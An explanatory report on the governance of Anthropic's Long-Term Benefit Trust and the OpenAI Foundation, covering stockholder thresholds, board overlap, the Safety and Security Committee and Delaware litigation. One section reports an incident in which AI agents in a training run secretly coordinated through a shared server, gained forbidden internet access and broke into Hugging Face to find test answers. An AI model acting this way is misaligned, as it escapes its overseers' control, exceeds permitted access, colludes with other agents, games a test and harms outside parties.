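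Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in 2024 that the Trust might have no power to do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had said that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but it had not said how large. If two or three investors held most of the votes, a supermajority might be easy to assemble. Amazon and Google were the obvious candidates because they had invested billions of dollars.

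On this view, the stockholders would not need to use the override, because trustees who knew they could lose their powers would avoid provoking anyone able to take them away. Stein-Perlman also worried about a statement from Morley and colleagues that the company and some long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust agreement, which sounded to him like another way to control the trustees.

He also suspected that Anthropic kept the percentages private because they would look bad, since it could easily have published them. This was the weakest part of the argument. Companies routinely keep investor agreements confidential, often because the investors want them to, and the percentages turned out to be less alarming than he had feared.

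### The 2024 thresholds

In June 2024, Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware and published the missing numbers. The company could change the articles that protect Class T stock only with a stockholder vote that met the charter's "Transfer Approval Threshold". Stockholders could meet it in two ways, both of which became harder in November 2025, a year after the Trust became entitled to a board majority.

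| Votes required | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Group route (all three needed)** | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock, from Anthropic's first large funding round | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| **Single-count route** | | |
| All votes except those of Class T | At least 75% | At least 85% |

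As a hypothetical example of who could block a change, suppose Anthropic's stockholders other than the Trust have 100 votes. The founders have 30, the Series A investors 10, later investors 40, and employees and other common stockholders 20.

Until November 2025, the group route would have needed just over 15 founder votes, 5 Series A votes and 20 votes from later investors. Stockholders with little more than 40 of the 100 votes could therefore have approved a change to the Trust, even if all the others objected. Since November 2025, the route has needed 22.5, 5 and 30 votes respectively, or 57.5 in total. The 20 votes held by employees and other common stockholders count only toward the 85 needed on the other route.

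Opponents of a change must block both routes. They need more than 15 votes to defeat the single count under the later rules. Defeating the group route takes more than 7.5 of the founders' votes, more than 5 of the Series A votes or more than 10 of the later investors' votes. If Anthropic's seven co-founders had equal holdings, any four of them would have about 17 votes and could block a change on their own. Two would have about 8.6, enough to stop the group route, but they would need about 6.5 more votes from allies to stop the single count.

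With these numbers, all the investors and employees together would have only 70 votes, so they could not override the Trust if the founders all opposed the override. The founders could not override it without investors either. Trustees who sided with the founders against impatient investors would therefore be quite safe. They would be in much more danger if they tried to restrain the founders and the investors also wanted the company to press ahead. The Trust was partly designed for this kind of dispute over a profitable but dangerous model.

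Shareholdings were not public in 2024, so outsiders could not do this calculation with actual figures. Stein-Perlman found that some Series C shares carried votes and others did not, but he could not tell which investors held which kind. The charter defined "Founders" by reference to the unpublished voting agreement.

### The 75% board vote

A change to the protected articles also needed the approval of at least 75% of the board. That meant four votes on a five-member board, and would mean five on a board of six or six on a board of seven. At each of these sizes, any two directors could block a change.

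Between May 2024 and May 2025 the board had four members, and Kreps was the only one the Trust had elected. If the rule counted directors in office rather than seats, the other three made up exactly 75% and could have approved a change without him. From July 2024 the Trust could have closed this gap by electing a second director, which would have reduced the other three to 60% of the board, but the trustees left it open for ten months.

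Once the Trust had two directors, the board vote became a strong defense if both opposed the change. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that stockholders could act without the trustees' agreement. If directors chosen by the trustees could stop any amendment, the stockholders' supermajority was not much of a failsafe. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic's description would be "odd and misleading" if it referred to the charter thresholds, and suggested it might refer to the trust agreement instead. After all, the group route required only simple majorities until November 2025.

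After reading the charter as amended in September 2026, loops reached a similar conclusion. The charter lets Class T stock convert to ordinary common stock only if both the Trust and a supermajority of several other share classes agree. On that reading, the stockholder vote further protects the Trust's powers, and any real power to override the Trust must be in the trust agreement.

An override in the agreement could bypass the charter's defenses. If the agreement let stockholders replace the trustees, for example, the new trustees could give whatever consent the charter required, without a charter amendment or the 75% board vote. A strong charter therefore could not settle the argument while the agreement was secret.

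### What changed Stein-Perlman's mind

Stein-Perlman later withdrew some of his criticism. Someone outside Anthropic told him that the enforcement clause was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. He had not verified this, but it fits the law of purpose trusts, which have no beneficiaries to enforce them. After trying to work out who held which shares, he also tentatively came to think that the charter's thresholds were "super reasonable".

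The worry about Amazon and Google has weakened further since then because neither company holds voting shares. According to Anthropic's prospectus, its non-voting Class N stock belongs mainly to strategic business partners. But that stock generally gains votes if its holder sells it to an unrelated buyer, so the number of votes outside the founders' holdings can grow without Anthropic issuing new shares.

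The Trust's conduct troubled him more than its legal rights did. The trustees had still not replaced Matheny or Christiano months after they left, and nobody had explained why the first director was appointed so late. He asked Anthropic to promise to announce major changes to the Trust publicly and promptly. He also asked it to publish the trust agreement or, failing that, to let one person he trusted read it in confidence and report any serious concerns.

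Until Anthropic filed the trust agreement in October 2026, outsiders could not see what majority was needed to change it or whether stockholders could dismiss a trustee.

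## The OpenAI Foundation's rights after the 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the company. A new PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have received shares reportedly worth about $30 billion. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), those shares would have given it no more power than any other minority stockholder. The nonprofit's directors, who could dismiss Altman by majority vote, would have been left in charge of a charity, with no say over whether the company released a dangerous model.

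State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring plan. Not For Private Gain, an April 2025 letter to both from former OpenAI employees, lawyers and advocates, objected that the nonprofit's directors owed a duty to the public, whereas a PBC's directors would only have to balance the mission against stockholders' interests. The attorneys general would also have lost most of their influence over the business.

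On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, but that it would remove the caps on investors' profits. It completed the restructuring on October 28. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI had made several changes because of its talks with the two attorneys general, who dropped any objection in return for 20 concessions.

The Foundation's rights may have been meant to prevent a takeover as well as to protect the mission. Not For Private Gain cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover bid by Musk. A right to choose every director can protect both a mission from impatient investors and the sitting directors from a hostile buyer.

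The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, came out with much more than the first proposal offered and much less than it had before.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 proposal | Since October 28, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the company | A minority stockholder's votes | Appoints all directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
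| Special right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a warrant |

The loss of the AGI right matters because Microsoft's license used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have kept such a system off the market altogether. The new terms with Microsoft remove that exclusion.

At closing, the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the Foundation also holds a warrant, which will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that this rewards speed when the public needs caution. The warrant probably has little effect on any one release, because a three-month delay would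 hardly change the share price in 2040. The 26% stake gives the Foundation a more immediate interest in sales that Anthropic's Trust does not have.

Musk asked a federal court to unwind the restructuring, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

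### OpenAI Class N stock

OpenAI set out the Foundation's rights in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), and Delaware's attorney general issued a closely matching statement. The Foundation's main right is the sole power to appoint all directors of the company, OpenAI Group PBC, while Anthropic's Trust elects only a majority of directors. The Foundation's power also took effect at once instead of growing over several years. It depends on Class N stock, which only the Foundation holds.

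The Foundation can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not make that power exclusive. Under the company's charter, stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. Delaware's usual rule would have let only the class that elected a director remove that director without cause, so this clause gives investors a power they would not normally have.

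The investors would currently struggle to use the two-thirds vote to remove a director whom the Foundation wanted to keep. Assuming one vote per share, if the Foundation voted its 26% against removal, the other stockholders would need about 90% of the remaining shares. Microsoft could block the removal by not voting. New share issues will make removal easier by diluting the Foundation's stake. If that stake fell to 15%, the others would need only about 78% of the remaining shares.

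Even if investors voted out a director, they could not pick the successor, since only the Foundation can fill the seat. But a director who expected to be removed for being too cautious might become less cautious. *Not For Private Gain* concludes that giving stockholders any power to remove directors weakens the Foundation's control.

OpenAI Class N stock carries consent rights as well. The company needs the Foundation's prior written approval to:

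- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- change the mission in its charter
- agree to a sale of the company or of material assets
- issue more OpenAI Class N stock
- create or issue other stock that votes on directors, with an exception for Class B shares used in acquisitions
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that does disproportionate harm to the holder of OpenAI Class N stock

The first of these is unusual because it requires an outsider's approval to change a policy that the company's board could normally rewrite alone. The last applies to changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", which closes the gap that left the investor unprotected in the *SBTS* case.

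The list protects the Foundation's position but gives it little power to direct the business. It does not cover the choice of chief executive, the budget or the release of a model. It probably does not cover an ordinary license to an investor either, although Microsoft's license was a large part of why the employees' threat to leave was so effective in 2023.

Only the OpenAI Foundation's board can decide to give up its Class N stock. Stockholders cannot take it away by a supermajority vote of the kind Anthropic built into its Trust. The appointment right and all six consent rights last only as long as the Foundation holds the stock, so one decision could end them all. The board would have to be able to justify that decision as serving the mission, and it must notify California's attorney general before agreeing to a charter amendment that weakens the stock. However, most of the Foundation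 directors who would decide also sit on the board that the stock is meant to control.

### A duty to consider only the mission

OpenAI Group's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity when they decide safety and security matters. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest", whereas an ordinary PBC's directors balance several interests.

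Suppose a new model is ready for sale. Two more months of testing would cost $1 billion in lost revenue and might reveal that the model can help criminals shut down hospital computers. An ordinary PBC's board could release the model immediately, after recording that it had weighed the danger against the revenue, but OpenAI Group's directors are not allowed to count the $1 billion as a loss to stockholders.

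Directors could still reach the same decision by appealing to the mission. A director might argue that the revenue would pay for safety research, or that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, and a court would find it very hard to tell whether the director believed either argument. The rule is useful nonetheless, because it makes directors argue from the public's interest and gives their colleagues a legal reason to reject other arguments.

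OpenAI's 2019 agreement put the mission ahead of profit in every decision. The new rule does so only for safety and security issues, and Not For Private Gain criticizes it for not clearly extending to matters such as lobbying, where the company's commercial interests may also conflict with the public's. The rule covers everything SSC members do in that role, but as of September 2026 OpenAI had not explained what else counts as a safety or security issue. It is unclear, for example, whether a contract to supply the military would be a security issue or an ordinary sale.

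No published ruling seems to have tested the mission-only rule either. In the MPower case, the Court of Chancery refused to apply a duty that contradicted a PBC's obligation to balance, and an OpenAI stockholder might argue that the mission-only rule contradicts it too. OpenAI's best answer would be that the rule is in its charter, and section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law lets a charter change how the board governs. That argument would be much weaker if the rule were only in a company policy.

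The attorneys general also required the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from its certificate of incorporation. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the document a key concession. But Not For Private Gain notes that the promise would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally.

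### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in 2024, after several public resignations and the closure of an earlier oversight group. DiBenedetto reports in *OpenAI launches new internal safety team with Sam Altman in control* that the committee was led by the directors Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, and had 90 days for its first review. Altman, the chief executive, was therefore helping to supervise the safety of his own company's work. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

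The restructuring kept the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as a committee of the Foundation's board. The committee oversees how OpenAI and the companies it controls handle safety and security when they develop and deploy models. It can require measures to reduce risk, such as limiting who may use a model, and can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

This amounts to a veto over model releases, which Anthropic's trustees do not have. The documents behind it are easier to change than those behind the Foundation's appointment right. Under the memorandum, a contract between the company and the Foundation gives the SSC an "effective approval right", and a Foundation board resolution dated September 15, 2024 defines the committee's authority. The two parties could agree to amend the contract, and the Foundation's board could pass a new resolution, without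 a vote of the company's stockholders, though they must keep California's attorney general informed. OpenAI had published neither document by September 2026, so outsiders could not tell exactly which actions need the committee's approval.

The SSC's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and may not be a director of the company. Kolter, the current chair, attends all meetings of the company's board and its committees as a non-voting observer. He receives everything the company regularly sends its directors, plus anything else it gives them about AI safety and security. The memorandum gives the chair "full observation rights" and lists none of the exceptions that venture investors' observers usually face.

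These rights are seriously limited because they cover only the information that the company's directors receive. If management doesn't tell the directors about a failed test, Kolter will not learn of it from the board papers. OpenAI's directors were similarly uninformed when the company released ChatGPT in 2022.

Another contract, the Support and Services Agreement, could help close the gap. The company must give the Foundation free access to the research, models, technology and employees the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and it cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. On paper, that makes this right stronger than the Anthropic trustees' right to information, but the Foundation still has to know what to ask for.

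### The committee's known interventions

Kolter testified about the SSC's record on May 12, 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that its questions or requests for data before a final review had led to delays on many other occasions. He also said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

His testimony is better evidence of influence than anything public about Anthropic's Trust. But OpenAI had an interest in the jury hearing that its nonprofit was in charge, and Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that the public does not know when or why the committee intervened. The delays may have lasted a few days because of missing paperwork or several months because of a dangerous capability. Two delays are also easier for a company to accept without complaint than the cancellation of its main product.

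The committee's hardest known case began inside the company and did not involve a release. On May 12, 2026, the same day as Kolter's testimony, an AI agent in one of OpenAI's training runs left a note for other agents on a shared internal server. The agents were supposed to work separately, and many were not allowed internet access. They used the server to exchange messages and found a way onto the internet. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers.

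OpenAI had several chances to stop this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access in late May. Not For Private Gain reports that on June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents' activity crashed the server on July 4, the company repaired it and restarted the tests within days. It connected its models to the break-in only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

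The SSC's known role began afterward. OpenAI (2026) announced that the committee was overseeing the review of the incident. Staff were regularly briefing it on strict new controls, which slowed research while the company fixed the weaknesses. OpenAI also planned to present the completed review to the committee. Its main public summary of the findings, in August, does not mention the committee. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the warning signs in May and June.

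A veto over releases could not have prevented this incident, since the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The SSC's authority also covers model development, so it could presumably have demanded that the tests stop. But the managers who handled the July server failure had not understood what the message board meant, so part-time directors who depended on them for news had little chance of finding out. A duty to tell the committee whenever a model escapes its test environment would have been more useful than a stronger veto.

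OpenAI has since tightened its process for handling internal alerts. If monitoring software raises one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also says it is writing clearer rules on who can stop a training run or approve its restart. Those rules would be a natural place to give the SSC a right to be notified.

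A second test came within weeks, on August 7, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). That level is defined in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the policy by August 18. The existing version, last updated in April 2025, before the restructuring, contained no safeguards for a Critical model and did not mention the SSC's power to halt a release.

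OpenAI paused some of its training and then released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 with stronger protections against misuse. It was the company's first model at the Critical level (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)). If the SSC followed the practice Kolter had described, it carried out a final review before the release. Later that month the company decided against releasing an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI presented this as its own choice, so the decision cannot simply be counted as a third formal delay by the committee. It may equally indicate that managers now hold back models they expect the committee to question.

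### Nearly the same people on both boards

In June 2026, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, all except Kolter, were also directors of the company. When the Foundation's board used its power to appoint the company's board, its members were mostly appointing themselves.

The main objection to the new structure is that seven people sit on both boards. As Foundation directors, they owe their duty to the mission and the public, but as company directors they must also look after stockholders. Not For Private Gain argues that even conscientious people would find it hard to keep track of which duty applies at any moment. If they came to put the company first, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them would be "effectively meaningless". It would then mainly protect them from large stockholders such as Microsoft. The six consent rights have the same weakness, since the seven could propose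 a merger as company directors and approve it as Foundation directors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* goes further and describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

OpenAI replies that shared directors "avoid fragmented governance" and make the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit. Directors who sit on the company's board see its papers and can question its managers, so they are less likely to learn of important events late or by chance, as OpenAI's outside directors did before November 2023. A separate Foundation board might know less and spend its time in disputes with the company, and staff would not know whose instructions to follow.

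But Kolter's position weakens OpenAI's argument. He receives the company's board papers and attends its meetings without owing duties to its stockholders, so a Foundation director does not need two seats to be well informed. Hansmann and Thomsen's Danish study also doesn't support the idea that separate boards are bad for business, since it linked more separation to higher profits, although it did not measure safety.

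The overlap does less harm on safety and security issues, where the company's directors must consider only the mission, so both of their roles require the same thing of them. The conflict is sharper over decisions the company classes as commercial, such as a large sale of computing services or a new license for Microsoft. It also affects the classification itself, because directors with two roles help decide what counts as a safety matter.

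The memorandum includes rules meant to limit conflicts of interest. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, although the company's chief compliance officer helps to provide it. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides whether a director's outside interests compromise that independence, as boards do under stock exchange rules. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, but according to *Not For Private Gain*, a majority of the directors have business links to OpenAI or interests in the industry. The two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

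### Paul Christiano's appointment

The memorandum also required that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director besides the SSC's chair serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who will attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He also joined the SSC.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the method of training models from human feedback. OpenAI's board considered him as a director in 2023. His appointment gives the SSC a second member with technical expertise, which Anthropic's trustees have mostly lacked since he stopped being one of them.

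He also remains an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will take no part in its model evaluations or in any of its work concerning OpenAI, so the government loses some of the evaluation expertise that the Foundation gained.

Whether Christiano's appointment meets OpenAI's commitment depends on how strictly the commitment is read. The memorandum requires "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI had described a second director who would "transition" to serving only there. Christiano was not a director in October 2025, so on a strict reading, someone who sat on both boards still had to leave the for-profit's board. On a looser reading, any sitting Foundation director qualifies, including Christiano, and every existing overlap can remain. If nobody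 else left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards after he joined, and they could outvote him and Kolter on any question that reached the full board.

### Two assessments, ten months apart

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. It suggested five signs to watch for over the following year: careful handling of directors' divided loyalties, a new Foundation director with relevant expertise, an independent chief executive for the Foundation, adequate staff for the SSC, and more openness with the public.

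By September 2026, shortly before Christiano's appointment, the coalition had found little progress on any of them. The Foundation had no chief executive. It had hired people to make grants, including the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, but there was no public sign that it employed anyone to help it oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization", although the nonprofit has a veto over model releases.

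The lack of staff is probably the most practical of these criticisms. The SSC's members have other jobs, and OpenAI has thousands of employees. Even with two experts on the committee, someone has to read incident reports every day and notice when an important one is missing. The Foundation can already require the company to provide employees and technology for this purpose at no charge, and its stake was worth close to $200 billion, so it could hardly claim to lack the money.

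The coalition also checked OpenAI's conduct against 20 commitments. It rated five as met, including the SSC's power to halt releases, and presumed that OpenAI had met eight more because nothing public suggested otherwise. It considered three potentially broken: the mission-only rule, the supply of resources to the Foundation and the independence of the company's directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

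Its argument about the mission-only rule is the weakest of the three. The Hugging Face incident showed poor monitoring and slow reactions, but the rule covers directors' reasons for their decisions, and there is no evidence that directors knew of the danger and put revenue first. The complaint about resources is stronger because the Foundation's apparent lack of oversight staff is directly relevant to what the company had promised to provide.

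### What a stock listing would change

On June 8, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for listing its shares. Confidential submission lets regulators review the document before investors see it (ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026)). OpenAI had made no final decision on timing (Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026)). By September, reports pointed to a listing in 2027 or sooner.

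The Foundation's rights under the memorandum last for as long as it holds OpenAI Class N stock, whereas most venture investors' rights end when a company lists. If banks or new investors wanted a vote on directors, the company would need the Foundation's approval to create shares with that right. The danger is that the Foundation's board might give up some of the Foundation's rights to make the shares easier to sell. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the SSC's contract will survive a listing, and to publish any approval the Foundation gives in the process.

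Selling new shares in a listing would also reduce the Foundation's percentage stake, making it easier for other stockholders to remove a director. They would still need two-thirds of the vote, which is harder to organize among thousands of public investors than among a few large ones. On Nasdaq, the company would probably qualify for the exemption from most independence rules, because a single holder has all the votes to elect directors. The requirement for an independent majority on the board would then come mainly from the memorandum.

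Pressure on the SSC would probably grow. If the committee halted a major release, the share price could fall within minutes, and the Foundation's wealth would fall with it. The mission-only rule would give the committee a clear legal answer to stockholders who objected, as long as the rule stayed in the charter.

If OpenAI published a prospectus, it would have to describe the Foundation's control, and the exhibits might include the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its veto. Outsiders would learn more about the Foundation's rights from these documents, as they did about Anthropic's trust when Anthropic filed its trust agreement.

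## Who can go to court when a right is ignored

An overseer can enforce a right in court only if the law lets it sue, which is not always the case. Most disputes over Anthropic's and OpenAI's governance would go to the Delaware Court of Chancery, where judges decide cases without juries and can order a company to act or to stop. The times below are rough and assume the person suing asks for a fast schedule.

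| What the company or overseer ignored | Who can sue | Court | Likely remedy | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A notice or consent right in the charter | The holder of the special stock | Chancery | An order to stop, or a ruling that the action is invalid | Days for a temporary order, months for a final one |
| An appointment right | Any stockholder or director | Chancery | A ruling on who the directors are | Weeks to a few months |
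| A contractual right to information or consultation | A party to the contract | The court the contract names, or Chancery | An order to hand over the records or hold the discussion | Weeks to months |
| A PBC's duty to balance | Stockholders with a large enough holding | Usually Chancery | An order to stop or a ruling of breach, rarely money | Months to years |
| The trustees' duties under a purpose trust | The enforcers named in the trust agreement | Chancery | An order to the trustees | Months |
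| OpenAI's promises to California | The state's attorney general | San Francisco Superior Court | Not specified in the agreement | Depends on the court |

### When a company skips a required notice

Suppose the trustees learn from an employee that Anthropic is about to sell control of the company without telling the Trust. Because the Trust holds Class T stock, it can ask the Court of Chancery for a temporary restraining order, which would stop the sale while the judge looks at the dispute. The trustees would have to show that they have an arguable claim, that the sale threatens harm that money could not repair, and that refusing the order would do more damage than granting it.

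A trust with no financial stake should meet the second requirement fairly easily. The company's best argument would probably be about the third, for example that the buyer will withdraw if the sale is delayed.

Winning in court would not permanently block the sale. The court would most likely order the company to give the five days' notice before selling, which helps only trustees who can elect a majority of the board.

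If the sale has already closed, the trustees would have to ask the court to undo it. *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002) is a useful precedent. The directors of SpectruMedix, a maker of scientific instruments, planned to issue stock that would take control from its chief executive, who held most of the votes. They hid the plan from him until the board meeting at which they issued the stock. The Court of Chancery set the stock issue aside because he could have removed the directors first if he had known. An overseer with the power to remove a board majority could make a similar argument, but the chief executive was also a director, and the court based its ruling on the other directors' unfairness to him, not on a notice clause in the charter.

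As in the Moelis case, the outcome would also depend on whether the court considered the sale void or only voidable. Delaware judges have traditionally treated actions that break the charter as void. But the company would argue that the sale was voidable because it had the power to make it and merely skipped a step. In *Klaassen v. Allegro* (2014), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to reinstate a chief executive who said that his board had ambushed him. It held that the dismissal was at most voidable and that he had waited too long to sue, having gone along with it for months. An overseer who discovers a skipped notice should therefore object in writing at once.

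Delaware also has a procedure for retroactively repairing defective corporate acts, including those that failed to follow the charter. It offers less help to a company that ignored a refusal. In *Nguyen v. View* (2017), a glass company closed a funding round after its founder withdrew his required consent. The Court of Chancery let him challenge the company's later attempt to ratify the round, reasoning that the procedure was for defective acts, not acts a stockholder had deliberately rejected. An overseer has a harder case if the company only skipped a required notice, because nobody has refused anything.

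None of these remedies works well after a model transfer, because a court can cancel shares but cannot make sure that a partner has deleted every copy of the model.

### Why five days requires a fast court

A defendant in the Court of Chancery normally has 20 days to answer a complaint. The Trust's notice period for a sale of control was five calendar days, so on that schedule the company could answer two weeks after the sale.

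The court can move much faster when it has to. On Monday, May 14, 2018, the broadcaster CBS sued its controlling stockholder, National Amusements, which held about 80% of the votes. The CBS board planned to meet that Thursday to issue new voting shares that would cut National Amusements' share of the votes to about 17%, and CBS asked for an order to stop National Amusements from interfering first. The judge heard the lawyers on Wednesday and refused the order on Thursday, three days after CBS sued.

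In a hypothetical dispute at Anthropic, the trustees receive notice at 6 p.m. on a Monday of a sale that can close at 6 p.m. on Saturday. They spend Tuesday reading the papers and finding a replacement for one of their directors, who supports the sale. On Wednesday they sign a written consent that removes the director and elects the successor. The chief executive says that the consent is defective and that the old director still has a vote. The trustees file suit on Thursday morning, and the judge hears both sides on Friday and stops the sale with an order that evening. Another day spent looking for a lawyer would have pushed the hearing to Saturday, the day the sale could close.

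The dispute over the director would continue under section 225 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets the Court of Chancery decide quickly who validly holds a board seat. Meanwhile, the judge can bar the company from making major decisions outside its ordinary business. That order may matter more to an overseer than the final ruling, because it keeps the company as it was when the dispute began.

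Information rights are too slow to help within the five-day notice period. A stockholder who demands records under section 220 generally has to give the company five business days to respond before suing, and by then the notice period is over. The trustees' separate information agreement might be quicker, but a judge would still have to interpret phrases such as "clearly unreasonable expense", and the company could hand over the documents the day after the sale without admitting that it was late.

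Trustees also need money to sue, since fast litigation in Delaware is expensive. Their right to request resources could arguably cover a law firm's fees, but the company would then decide whether to pay for a lawsuit against itself. A better arrangement would give the trustees a legal budget and a law firm before any dispute arises.

At OpenAI, the difficulty is finding someone willing to sue. If the company ignored one of the Foundation's consent rights, the Foundation would be the natural plaintiff, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board and would be suing over their own decision. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board, but they probably could not sue on its behalf, because the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Schoon v. Smith* (2008) that being a director does not by itself entitle someone to sue for the corporation. They could complain to an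 attorney general.

### The duty to balance

Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, stockholders can sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance the interests the law requires them to weigh only if they hold enough shares, individually or together. The minimum is 2% of the shares, which would cost $20 billion at a company worth $1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's size. If that company listed its shares on a stock exchange, $2 million worth would be enough, one ten-thousandth as much.

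The Trust itself almost certainly owns too little stock to sue alone. It owns a single Class T share, according to loops, and that share has no market price. Anthropic created the Trust to make sure its directors balance competing interests properly. If they don't, the Trust can replace them but cannot sue them unless other stockholders join the case.

The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake easily meets section 367's minimum for bringing suit. A stockholder below the minimum might argue that section 367 does not apply to a breach of OpenAI's mission-only rule, because the section covers suits over the statutory duty to balance and the rule is a separate charter provision. No court seems to have considered this argument.

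Anyone who meets the minimum must still deal with section 365, which sets the lenient standard for balancing and largely protects directors from having to pay damages. Delaware companies usually have a charter clause that frees directors from damages for carelessness, but the clause cannot cover disloyalty or bad faith. Under the Delaware Code, a failure to balance counts as neither for this purpose, unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Owning the company's stock is not by itself a conflict, so a director with a large shareholding could lose a case over approving a dangerous release and owe no damages.

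A company could adopt a stricter duty, since the statute allows its charter to treat a failure to balance as a breach of loyalty. But good directors might then refuse to serve, because they would risk their own savings over decisions on which reasonable people disagree.

Hardly any case law shows how a judge would apply the standard, and the MPower ruling of July 2026 left the question open. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, Associated Press, 2026) calls the use of the PBC form at companies potentially worth trillions of dollars "uncharted territory".

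Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor Ortutay interviewed, uses Twitter to explain the purpose of a PBC. When Elon Musk offered to buy the company in 2022, its directors might have thought him the wrong person to police public debate. But his price was so far above their advisers' valuation that, in Gadinis's view, refusing it would have breached their duties. A PBC's directors would have had more freedom to refuse, though they would not have been required to.

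Stockholders can also use the duty to oppose safety measures, because their financial interests are among the things directors must balance. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic is expected to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it loses billions of dollars. A fund that had lost patience could buy $2 million of stock and claim that the board gave profit too little weight. It would face the same lenient standard and would probably lose. Still, investors have the most reason to use section 367, and most investors who sue want more money.

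### Who can enforce the Trust

The Trust's trustees can also neglect their duties. Section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code, which covers trusts with a noncharitable purpose, determines who may take them to court. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103* rewrote the section in August 2025, and the new version applies to both existing and new trusts.

The trust agreement can name an "enforcer", and if none is able and willing to serve, the Court of Chancery can appoint one. Someone with an interest in the trust's purpose may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but a "general public interest" is not enough. The agreement can also give one person the exclusive right to sue. An ordinary member of the public would probably have no standing to enforce a trust devoted to making AI go well, because everyone shares that interest.

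Anthropic's agreement lets the company and groups of long-standing stockholders go to court. This clause worried Zach Stein-Perlman in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. If the trustees elected directors who were likely to delay a lucrative model by a year, large stockholders could claim that the trustees had neglected the profit side of their purpose. Even a weak case would put unpaid or lightly paid trustees through months of depositions, and the threat of one might be enough to deter them from electing such directors.

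Morley and colleagues present the clause as a way to balance the trustees' independence with accountability. If nobody could sue, trustees could sell their votes or stop turning up without consequences, and the statute lets the drafters choose who can. The required holding period also makes it harder for an investor to buy a stake just to sue the trustees.

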